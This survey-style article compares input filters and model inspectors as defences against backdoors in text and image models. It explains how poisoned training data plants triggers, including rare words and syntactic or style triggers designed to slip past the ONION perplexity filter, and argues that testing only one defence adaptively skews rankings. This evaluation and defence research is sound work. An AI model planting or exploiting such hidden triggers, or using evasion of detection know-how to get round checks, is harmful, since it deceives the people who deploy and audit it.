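# Comparing input filters and model inspectors for backdoors when only one side faces adaptive attacks

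## Backdoors, input filters and model inspectors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a machine-learning model, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure, a writing style or an image pattern. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

Backdoor defences fall into two broad families. An input filter screens or alters inputs without examining or changing the model's internals. A model inspector examines the model's activations (the numbers its neurons output while processing an input) or its weights (the numbers set by training), or searches the model for a trigger. How hard each defence seems to beat depends on how hard someone has tried to beat it, so results for a filter attacked by someone who studied it are not directly comparable with results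 for an inspector tested against off-the-shelf attacks.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) put a backdoor in a classifier that sorts Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into positive and negative. They took some positive reviews, signed each with the made-up name "travelerthehorse", labelled them negative and added them to the training set. The classifier then had to learn both the ordinary difference between praise and complaint and a rule that the signature means "negative" whatever the review says. After training, it classified positive reviews as negative whenever the signature appeared at the end.

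In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did much the same with images of American traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limit signs. Later they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

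Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's chosen output. The traffic-sign model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured a text backdoor whose trigger was a rare word inserted into sentences from film reviews. Its ASR was 100% in BERT, a widely used language model.

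When measuring attack success rate (ASR), Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude from the triggered test set every input that already belongs to the attacker's target class. Otherwise, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 50% on a balanced two-class task, because half the correct answers would match the attacker's label. Ordinary mistakes also raise the ASR. A sentiment model that errs on 8% of sentences will give some triggered ones the attacker's label by accident, so an ASR of a few per cent may remain even after a defence has completely removed the backdoor.

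Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and an attacker wants it to stay unchanged. BERT scored 92.20% on the film-review sentences without the backdoor and 90.88% with it. The traffic-sign model averaged 90.0% without a backdoor and 89.3% with one. That average hid a larger drop on genuine speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Defenders also watch clean accuracy because a filter that alters inputs can damage ordinary ones.

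Poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, but some papers count it over a single class and others over the whole training set. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the negative class, which is about 5% of the whole set when there are two classes of equal size. With ten equal classes, it would be about 1%. Guo and colleagues use separate symbols for the two quantities, and comparing results across papers requires checking which one each paper reports. Rates vary widely in the image literature. Guo and colleagues' survey includes a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier with an ASR above 99% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and one in a face-recognition model, triggered by a pair of glasses, with an ASR above 90% at a rate of about 0.01%.

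### Three places to look

Guo and colleagues sort defences for image and video classifiers by whether the detector examines a run-time input, a training example or a finished model. The same categories work for text, and they largely determine what the defender must have.

A perplexity filter such as ONION works on the input as it arrives. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent text scores low. ONION deletes words that greatly raise a sentence's perplexity, such as the "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie." The defender needs a reference language model (Qi, Chen and colleagues used GPT-2) and some clean, labelled text to set the deletion threshold. The defender doesn't need the suspect model's training set or weights, so the filter can protect a model that runs on someone else's server. Its verdict is about particular words in the input. Speed matters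 more here than elsewhere because every input must pass through the detector before the model can answer.

Some input filters also query the model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, a rival method for text, which adds a perturbation to the input and measures how far the model's output probability falls. It falls a lot for clean text and only a little for text with a trigger. RAP still counts as an input filter because, at run time, it computes its score from the model's outputs without reading the model's activations.

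Activation clustering, the method for which Chen and colleagues built their film-review backdoor, runs every training example through the trained model, splits the activations for each class into two groups and tests whether either group looks poisoned. The defender needs the labelled training set and access to the internals of a model trained on it. The method doesn't require trusted clean data, and Chen and colleagues present this as the advance over earlier defences. The method judges individual training examples, so the defender can delete the bad ones and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training.

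Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training set to run through it. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on that situation and initially excluded the search for poisoned data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight classifiers, which reduce a model's weights to summary numbers and learn from a collection of models labelled clean or poisoned which patterns go with a backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights and the labelled collection, which somebody has to train first. Some later TrojAI rounds supplied only one clean model and one poisoned one, to see how teams would manage. The classifier outputs the probability that the model contains a backdoor.

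Trigger inversion is also used to decide whether a model is backdoored. It searches for an input pattern that makes the suspect model give one chosen output. It can work without a collection of labelled models but tends to require clean data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists five such methods for image classifiers and marks all five as needing clean data.

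| Defence | What the defender must have | What the verdict concerns | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, on the input at run time | A reference language model; clean text for the threshold | This input | Fall in ASR; loss of clean accuracy |
| Activation clustering, on training examples | The labelled training set; a model trained on it, with access to its activations | This training example | Accuracy and F1 over training examples |
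| Weight classifier, on the finished weights | The weights; models labelled clean or poisoned | This model | ROC-AUC over models |
| Trigger inversion, on the finished model | Access to the model; usually clean data | This model | ROC-AUC over models |

Real defences do not always fit one row. ONION can screen a training set for outlier words before any model exists. IBD-PSC, a defence for image classifiers that Xu and colleagues also list, gives verdicts on run-time inputs but needs access to the model's internals. A defence's family depends on what it examines, so ONION is still an input filter when it is applied to training text, and IBD-PSC is a model inspector even though its verdicts concern inputs.

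The scores in the last column need more care than they usually get, because "model inspector" covers two tasks. Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples within one training set, while a weight classifier looks for backdoored models within a collection. In the film-review experiment, clustering split the 5,277 examples in the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479, and Chen and colleagues report 100% accuracy at finding the poison. That score covers thousands of classified examples but only one trained model, so the whole experiment would be a single test case for a weight classifier.

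The scores are also calculated differently. If 10% of a class is poison, a detector that flags nothing is right 90% of the time, so Chen and colleagues also report the F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poison with the share of the poison that is flagged, and it is high only when both are high. TrojAI began with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues explain that early detectors often gave the right yes-or-no answer but poorly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities to suit the score. TrojAI later settled on ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 for guessing.

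An F1 of 99% for clustering and a ROC-AUC of 0.90 for a weight classifier do not show that clustering is the better defence. To compare the two, a tester would have to turn the clustering results into a yes or no for each model, then count the errors over many models, including a good number of clean ones. The clean models are needed because clustering splits every class in two whether or not it contains poison, so the verdict depends on the step that interprets the split.

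### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker knows

The defences available depend on what the attacker controls. A poison-only attacker can alter some training data but not the training process. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version for images, in which the attacker controls a small part of the data and the victim trains a model from scratch on the poisoned dataset. Guo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who leaves poisoned samples on the internet for anyone collecting data to pick up.

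A supply-chain attacker controls training or edits the weights and hands over the finished model. Gu and colleagues consider such an attacker, whose victim either pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads one and adapts it. The attacker may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, but the victim chooses the architecture, and the model must do well on test data the attacker has never seen. Adapting the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American traffic-sign model to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

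Against a supply-chain attacker, the defender generally never sees the training set, so they can't use activation clustering on training examples. They can still use input filters, weight classifiers and trigger inversion. A poison-only attacker has to get past all of these and clustering as well, but can influence the weights only through the data. A comparison can therefore mislead if it sets a weight classifier that fails against someone who edits weights beside a clustering method that succeeds against someone who can only add examples, because the classifier faced a stronger attacker.

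Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the defence. A static attack is an existing attack used as published, without changes for the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of that defence in order to defeat it. Activation clustering relies on latent separability, the tendency of poisoned and clean examples to form distinct clusters in a model's activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against activation clustering, using poisoned image data that weakens this tendency so that the clusters overlap while the ASR stays high.

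The same poisoned data, used as published against a weight classifier, is a static attack, because nobody designed it to evade weight classifiers. Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence it is used against, so a paper that calls an attack adaptive without naming the defence leaves out necessary information. Stealth alone does not make an attack adaptive. WaNet, an attack on image classifiers, warps pictures too slightly for people to notice, yet Xu and colleagues point out that it leaves clearly separable activations. They find that attackers typically design for one type of defence and ignore the others.

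Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call a trigger static when it is the same for every input and dynamic when it varies between inputs. Here, "static" describes the attack rather than the trigger, so an off-the-shelf attack with a dynamic trigger is still static. Of the 183 defence papers in their survey, about 58% considered an adaptive attacker.

Testing two kinds of defence against two kinds of attack gives four possible results. A matched test compares a filter and an inspector that both face adaptive attackers with equal knowledge, access and effort, so both results come from the right-hand column below. A one-sided test compares diagonally opposite results, such as the starred pair, where the filter faces an adaptive attack and the inspector a static one. Any gap between the starred results combines the difference between the defences with the difference between the attacks.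 Comparing the unstarred results has the same problem in the opposite direction, because the inspector faces the adaptive attack and the filter the static one.

| | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Input filter** | Perplexity filter against rare-word triggers (text) | ★ Perplexity filter against triggers designed to read fluently (text) |
| **Model inspector** | ★ Activation clustering against stop signs with a sticker (images) | Activation clustering against poisoned data designed to make activations overlap (images) |

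## How one-sided adaptive testing changes a ranking

Testing only one of two defences against adaptive attacks misstates the gap between them, always in favour of the other defence. Simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### The error in a one-sided comparison

Let S be a defence's detection rate under static attacks, and let W be its lowest detection rate over all the attacks that the attacker's knowledge, access and effort allow. The difference, d = S − W, is how far the detection rate falls under the best allowed attack. When the allowed attacks include the static ones, as they normally do, d cannot be negative. Subtracting one defence's rate from another's requires both rates to measure the same thing at the same false-alarm rate, and the scores in the previous section do not meet that condition.

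Write I for the inspector and F for the filter. Someone who expects a determined attacker wants to know W_I − W_F. A one-sided test that attacks only the filter reports S_I − W_F instead. Because S_I = W_I + d_I,

S_I − W_F = (W_I − W_F) + d_I

The bracketed term is the true gap, and the error is exactly d_I, the inspector's untested drop. The error does not depend on the filter's own drop, so once a tester has found the filter's worst case, further testing of the filter cannot reduce the error.

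The next table uses invented figures. Under static attacks, the filter detects 95% of backdoors and the inspector detects 90%. In the worst case, the filter detects 30% and the inspector 20%. Gaps and errors are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours the inspector.

| Test (invented figures) | Inspector | Filter | Reported gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for both | 20% | 30% | −10 | 0 |
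| Adaptive attack on the filter only | 90% | 30% | +60 | +70 |
| Adaptive attack on the inspector only | 20% | 95% | −75 | −65 |
| Static attacks on both | 90% | 95% | −5 | +5 |
| Strong attack on the filter, weak one on the inspector | 70% | 30% | +40 | +50 |

In the second row, the inspector seems 60 points better than the filter but is actually 10 points worse. The 70-point error equals the inspector's drop from 90% to 20% under adaptive attack.

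In the third row, the tester instead attacks only the inspector. The test then reports W_I − S_F, which equals the true gap minus d_F, so it favors the filter by 65 points, the size of the filter's untested drop. The order happens to be correct here, and only the margin is wrong. If the inspector's worst rate were 40% instead of 20%, it would truly be 10 points ahead, but the same test would put it 55 points behind.

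A one-sided test can still sometimes show which defense is better. If the inspector faces only static attacks and still scores below the filter's worst rate under adaptive attacks, the filter is better, because adaptive attacks could only lower the inspector's score. A win for the side that faced only static attacks is less reliable. The ranking is wrong if adaptive attacks would lower that side's score by more than its measured lead.

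Two one-sided tests in opposite directions bound the true gap, which in the invented case lies between −75 and +60. Together they also include both worst rates, so a reader could subtract one from the other to get the gap itself. That works only if the two studies used the same data, models and attacker, which separate papers seldom do.

### A weak attack on one side

No tester can be sure of having found W. A real attack gives some measured rate A, which is at least as high as W, and leaves a remainder u = A − W that nobody has exposed. A comparison that attacks both sides therefore reports

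A_I − A_F = (W_I − W_F) + (u_I − u_F)

In the extreme case, a one-sided test, u_F is zero and u_I equals d_I. Adding a weak adaptive attack on the inspector removes only part of the error. In the last row of the table, that attack lowers the inspector's result from 90% to 70%, but the wrong defence still leads by 40 points.

Researchers worked this out for a single defence while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly at run time to make a model err and which need no planted backdoor. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true risk under the worst allowed alteration minus the risk that the attack demonstrates. They point out that an ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average error, but a test with any particular attack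 is biased towards making the defence look good. Collecting more test inputs doesn't remove that bias. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides the same shortfall into three parts. Two of these arise when the attack optimises a poor stand-in for success and when its search misses damaging inputs.

A weak adaptive attack has led to real defences being ranked in the wrong order. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined thermometer encoding, a defence for image classifiers that rewrites each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Its developers had combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and tested the combination with an attack they designed for it. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes,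 compared with 47% for adversarial training alone under the same limit on how far the attacker could alter an image. A stronger attack cut the combination's accuracy to 30%, 17 points below adversarial training alone.

In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, had already reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with more access should do at least as well, so 80% could not have been the worst case.

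An adaptive attack can be weaker than the static attack it replaces. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defences against three attack methods that hide instructions in material a language model reads. It ran each pairing with and without adapting the attack to the defence. The adapted version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 pairings and worse in the other eight. The suspected cause is that some defended models were still vulnerable but gave the attack's search a poor signal to follow.

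W must therefore be the lowest rate that any attack achieves, including static ones. Backdoor defences for images need the same caution. When Abad and colleagues tested compatibility clustering on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, the BadNets attack from 2017 still had an ASR of 93.8%.

Under the formula, equally weak attacks on both sides would inflate both scores by the same amount, so the gap between them would still be correct. But the same attacks are not equally weak against different defences. DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark of defences against adversarial examples in images, generated attacks on an undefended model and tested every defence with them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects that this measures only whether attacks carry over from one model to another.

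The defence NAT had DEEPSEC's highest average score on CIFAR-10, although earlier direct attacks had shown it to be less accurate than another form of adversarial training. Averaging was also misleading because an attacker would choose the most effective attack, not a random one. Carlini ran one of the benchmark's attacks 16 times and found that its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to make many of the benchmark's pairwise differences meaningless.

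A public contest had much the same problem. A denoising defence for image classifiers won it against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they would face. In the replication by Uesato and colleagues, the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against attacks made against the undefended model. A direct attack reduced that to 0%. Accuracy with random resizing and padding, the technique behind the runner-up, fell from 36% to about 1%. The contest had ranked the two defences by S, but W was close to zero for both.

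### How large the untested drop can be

Uesato and colleagues also tested an image detector that works much like a perplexity filter for text. It scores how likely each picture is under a model of natural images and flags the unlikely ones. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker made pictures that both fooled the classifier and scored as likely under the image model, the detector caught none. In the notation above, d was 99.7 points.

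PixelDefend, the counterpart of an input filter here, uses the same kind of image model to repair pictures before a classifier sees them. Uesato and colleagues confirmed that it kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack its developers had used, which was crafted against the undefended network and then transferred. Adversarial training had scored 47%, but against an attack aimed directly at the trained model. Comparing the two scores is therefore one-sided, and PixelDefend appears to lead by 28 points. A direct attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, which put it 37 points behind. The one-sided comparison was thus off by 65 points, which, as in the formula, equals the drop in PixelDefend's accuracy that had gone untested.

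The starting figure is open to some dispute. Athalye and colleagues, who independently broke PixelDefend and reached 9%, report that its developers claimed 46%. If the starting figure were 46%, the two defences would have looked level, and the untested drop would have been 37 points.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences against adversarial examples were evaluated against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by the time they wrote. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Almost all of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack; two had none, and one more had no explicit one.

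The losses that Tramèr and colleagues inflicted are therefore mostly what remained after the developers' own adaptive attacks, which is u rather than d. Four of their cases used CIFAR-10 with the same limit on altering the image:

| Defence (images) | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | over 52 |
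| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | about 13 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | 18 |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | about 50 |

The four defences scored within seven points of one another before adaptive testing and nearly 44 points apart afterwards. Anyone choosing by the first column might have picked error-correcting codes, which proved almost useless under adaptive attack. Mixup inference appeared to hold up, but it added little, since its underlying classifier scored 42.5% without it.

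None of these results required a new kind of attack. A fifth defence trains several models to disagree with one another. Running a familiar attack for longer and with better settings cut its accuracy from 48.4% to 10%, and repeating that attack and adding a second familiar one cut it to 0%. The detection rate of a detector in the same collection fell from a reported 71.4% to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem was how researchers ran their evaluations, since the technical tools for a proper test already existed.

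Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same gap with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they overcame twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported near-zero success for attackers.

Some defences, however, lose almost nothing under adaptive attack. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, they defeated six completely and one partly, but they could not lower the robustness claimed for the other two, both of which relied on adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues tried a different kind of attack on an adversarially trained model and found only 0.2% of images on which it succeeded and the usual attack failed. So no standard discount can correct a one-sided comparison. Taking 50 points off every untested inspector would underrate one whose static score was accurate and overrate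 one whose score would have fallen to zero.

These numbers don't carry over directly to backdoors. Someone making adversarial examples can tailor each input to a finished model, but a backdoor attacker has to choose how to trigger the behaviour before handing over the data or the model. Even so, this history gives good reason to expect that some backdoor defences would perform much worse under adaptive attack. The later sections on filters, activations and weights give the available measurements for particular defences.

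### What a survey of 183 papers can and cannot show

Of the 183 backdoor papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 106 (58%) considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Almost all of the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025.

The survey's count of 58% contradicts its introduction, which says researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them. The count is the better guide, and the conclusion repeats it, but it still leaves more than 70 papers with no adaptive test. Adaptive testing is rarer in at least one neighbouring field. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), which reviews attacks on AI systems that search and summarise sources, found 14 works that evaluated defences and almost no adaptive evaluation among them.

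The static attacks in the backdoor papers are mostly old. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, are the most common, and the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. The typical paper tests one to five attacks and compares its method with five or six earlier defences. The most popular of those defences also date from 2021 or earlier.

This affects S as well as W. A defence's static rate depends on which static attacks the tester picked, and conspicuous attacks will raise it. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places. WaNet, for example, is invisible in the picture but obvious in the activations, while another attack may be the reverse. Only 9 of the 183 papers report any measurement of how stealthy their attacks are. For the rest, a reader often can't tell whether a high static rate reflects a good defence or an attack that was easy to detect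 in the place that defence examines.

The survey cannot show how often a comparison was one-sided. Abad and colleagues recorded whether each paper tested an adaptive attacker, what that attacker knew and which earlier defences the paper used for comparison, but not whether those defences faced adaptive attacks of their own. A paper among the 58% may have tested every method in its results table against equally strong attacks. It may also have tested its own method against an adaptive attack and the others only against standard attacks, or its own method against a weak attack and the others against a strong one.

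The remaining 42% could also include one-sided comparisons. Suppose a paper proposes a new inspector and designs no attack against it, but tests both the inspector and activation clustering against a published attack designed to defeat clustering. Clustering then faces an adaptive attack, while the new inspector faces a static one. A yes-or-no record of whether the paper tested an adaptive attacker would miss this difference. It also wouldn't measure how much effort went into the attack, and nearly all of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined would have been recorded as a "yes".

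### How comparisons become one-sided without intent

A researcher who has spent months making a defence work is badly placed to break it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that it is easy at this stage to assume the defence is sound, especially when the standard attacks fail. They urge developers to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that their defence doesn't work. Developers don't need this change of attitude to test rival methods. They usually propose a new defence because an earlier one has a weakness, so they have already looked for that weakness and may well open their paper with it.

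Reusing attacks has a similar effect and is harder to notice. As Carlini and colleagues observe, existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences, so they may well work poorly against a new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that papers commonly reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how it should change. Every defence in the results table then faces the same list of attacks, but the list includes attacks designed for the older defences and none designed for the newest. This gives the newest defence an advantage that will last only until somebody studies it.

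Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. The same problem can arise when developers patch a defence in response to an attack. Under the definition that Athalye and colleagues use, an adaptive attack comes after the defence is fully specified, so the patched defence needs a new adaptive attack. Until it is tested against one, its good score against the old attack is a static result.

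Papers that propose attacks have the opposite bias, favouring whichever family of defences the attack was not built for. Xu and colleagues found that most target a single type of defence, so such a paper tends to contain one adaptive result and several static ones. The attack's designers have little reason to go further because, as Athalye and colleagues note, one successful method is enough to show that an attacker can bypass a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If an attack on perplexity filters doesn't change a weight classifier's score, that is a fair observation about the attack, but a later reader who takes it as evidence that weight classifiers are safer is making a one-sided comparison.

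Publication standards add to this. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across many models, datasets and adapted attackers. A team that finds an attack that breaks its own defence therefore makes its paper harder to publish, so even a team acting in good faith may stop searching a little early.

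Careful authors can also bias a comparison against their own defence. The usual advice, including the guidelines from Carlini and colleagues, is that researchers should attack the defence they are proposing. There is less guidance on the rival methods in the same table. A team that follows the advice thoroughly, but runs its rivals' published code only against stock attacks, reports its own W beside everyone else's S. Compared with each rival, its defence then looks worse than it should by the amount that rival's score would fall under adaptive attack. Avoiding this requires a protocol that covers both sides, which a later section describes.

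A less obvious source of imbalance is the work each attempt takes. Testing another phrase against a perplexity filter takes one pass through a language model, whereas testing another idea against a weight classifier usually means training or editing another poisoned model. A tester who spends two weeks on each side will therefore make far more attempts on the filter, and is likely to leave a larger remainder, u_I, on the inspector.

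Whether that difficulty should count in the inspector's favour depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. If the real attacker has the same two weeks, the difficulty is a real obstacle and belongs in W. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits of this kind for adversarial examples, arguing that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A supply-chain attacker with the resources to train hundreds of models would go well past the point where a two-week test stopped.

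## Perplexity filters and triggers made of syntax or style

ONION defends a model by deleting suspicious words, so it can only stop triggers made of words it can single out. In 2021, the research group that developed ONION published two attacks without such words, one triggered by a sentence structure and the other by a writing style. Both kept nearly all of their attack success rate (ASR) with ONION running.

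### How ONION scores a sentence

ONION starts by measuring the perplexity of the whole sentence, p_0, with a reference language model. It then deletes the first word, measures the perplexity of what is left, puts the word back and does the same for each of the others. Word i gets a suspicion score

f_i = p_0 − p_i

where p_i is the perplexity of the sentence without that word. A large positive score means that the sentence reads much more naturally without it. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting the classifier's accuracy.

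The next table uses invented perplexities for the sentence "The plot cf is dull", where "cf" is the trigger. The full sentence has a perplexity of 600, and the threshold is 100.

| Word deleted | Perplexity without it, p_i | Score, f_i |
|---|---|---|
| The | 640 | −40 |
| plot | 610 | −10 |
| cf | 110 | +490 |
| is | 650 | −50 |
| dull | 585 | +15 |

Only "cf" passes the threshold. It rarely occurs in running text, so a language model gives a low probability both to it and to the word that follows. Deleting it removes both low probabilities, which lowers the perplexity. Deleting an ordinary word tends to make the sentence ungrammatical, which raises the perplexity.

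In real sentences, ONION can also remove harmless words. In one film review, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen". When Qi and colleagues tested rare-word triggers in BERT on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the filter caught about 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from triggered sentences were harmless. Removing harmless words did little damage, since clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The filter lowered ASR only where it removed the trigger. ASR was 100% in the 222 sentences that kept their trigger and 18% in the 690 that lost it, or 38% overall.

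It did worse when the trigger was an inserted sentence, because deleting one word of a fluent sentence leaves the others in place. On the same reviews, ASR fell only from 100% to about 76%. Qi and colleagues also tried two search algorithms for choosing combinations of words to delete, but these worked no better and took longer.

The group's later papers repeated much the same inserted-sentence test but got quite different results, with ASRs of 81% and 31% after filtering. The run with the 31% ASR also lost the most clean accuracy, 3.0 points compared with about 1.8 in the other two, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the gap. An ASR under ONION is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the filter reduced clean accuracy.

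### Triggers with no single word to remove

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses sentence structure as the trigger. The attack rewrites some training sentences to open with a subordinate clause and gives them the attacker's label. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The classifier learns to connect the structure with the label, whatever the sentence is about. Rewriting a later input the same way activates the backdoor.

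Suppose the table's sentence about the dull plot is reworded as "When you follow it, the plot is dull", with an invented perplexity of 90. Deleting "you" or "is" breaks the grammar and raises the perplexity, so those words get negative scores. The highest score might be +6, for "dull", which is far below the threshold of 100. Even if ONION deleted "When", the rest of the opening clause and its comma would remain. The trigger is a property of the whole sentence, which may also hinder trigger inversion, as a later section discusses.

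Style triggers work on the same principle. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote training examples with a style-transfer system, which changes how a text is written while trying to keep its meaning. They tried the styles of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. The biblical version of "It's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" begins "This is a mighty work of the lord". The style doesn't depend on any single word, and most of the words are common.

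Both papers attacked BERT. *Hidden Killer* also attacked BiLSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and *Mind the Style of Text!* also attacked ALBERT and DistilBERT, two smaller relatives of BERT. The table gives the BERT results, and its rare-word rows come from *Hidden Killer*.

| Trigger (text, BERT) | Dataset | ASR without ONION | ASR with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Film reviews | 100% | 40.3% |
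| Rare words | Offensive language | 100% | 52.7% |
| Rare words | News topics | 100% | 52.3% |
| Syntactic | Film reviews | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Syntactic | Offensive language | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Syntactic | News topics | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Biblical style | News topics | 97.6% | 97.3% |

The other results were similar. The syntactic trigger's largest drop in ASR was 5.2 points, on news topics in a BERT model that was trained further on clean data after the poisoning. The style trigger's largest drop was on hate speech in DistilBERT, from 90.2% to 84.1%.

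Scoring whole sentences would not obviously help. On film reviews, sentences with the syntactic trigger were more fluent on average than ordinary reviews, with a GPT-2 perplexity of 187 against 224. Reviews with a rare word inserted averaged 302. Style-triggered sentences averaged 162, but this may be partly because the style-transfer system also uses GPT-2 to write its text. A filter using an unrelated reference model might give them a higher perplexity.

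People also did badly at spotting syntax and style triggers. Annotators read 200 film-review sentences, 40 of them with a trigger, and marked the ones they thought a machine had altered. Their F1 score for finding the triggered sentences was 72.5% for rare words but 9.9% for syntax. The same exercise with style triggers gave an F1 score of 15.1%.

In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) moved syntactic triggers to an earlier stage. Their supply-chain attacker plants several of them in a general-purpose language model, and the backdoors survive when a victim adapts the model to their own task. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, ASR stayed between 75% and 98.75% under ONION. Earlier attacks on general-purpose models, which used rare words or symbols, lost 70% on average.

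However, long reviews are easy for an attacker because perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so one odd word among several hundred barely changes it. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that ONION could not defend IMDB even against inserted triggers. This conflicts with the 70% loss that Cheng and colleagues measured for such triggers, though differences in set-up may explain the conflict. The results on single sentences are a fairer test of the filter.

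All of these filtering results come from models that are small by current standards. BERT has 110 million parameters, and the largest model that Cheng and colleagues attacked has about 1.5 billion. Attack research has since moved to larger models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) applies style triggers to large language models, and *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) combines subtle style attributes with poisoned examples that keep their correct labels.

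Recent defence papers still use the attacks from 2021. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reuses both, and cites the original style paper for an ASR above 90% and strong resistance to ONION. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) uses the syntactic attack with the same sentence structure as *Hidden Killer*. These papers test pruning and unlearning, and the 2021 attacks are not adapted to these defences. They don't extend the ONION results to larger models.

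### Are these attacks adaptive?

The 2021 attackers certainly knew the defence. Fanchao Qi is the first author of the ONION paper and of both attack papers, and *Hidden Killer* argues for a different trigger on the grounds that inserted words are easy to filter. It also discards rewritten sentences that have very high perplexity under GPT-2, the reference model ONION uses. Cheng and colleagues likewise keep only the more fluent rewritten text, and say this partly explains their attack's resistance to ONION.

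None of these attacks was optimised against ONION's word score or its threshold, though. The style attack picks the style that the victim model can most easily tell from ordinary text, without considering perplexity. The attacks are adaptive in that their design avoids the filter's main assumption, that a trigger is something foreign which can be cut out of a sentence. Because they weren't tuned against the filter itself, they are only loosely adaptive and could understate its worst case.

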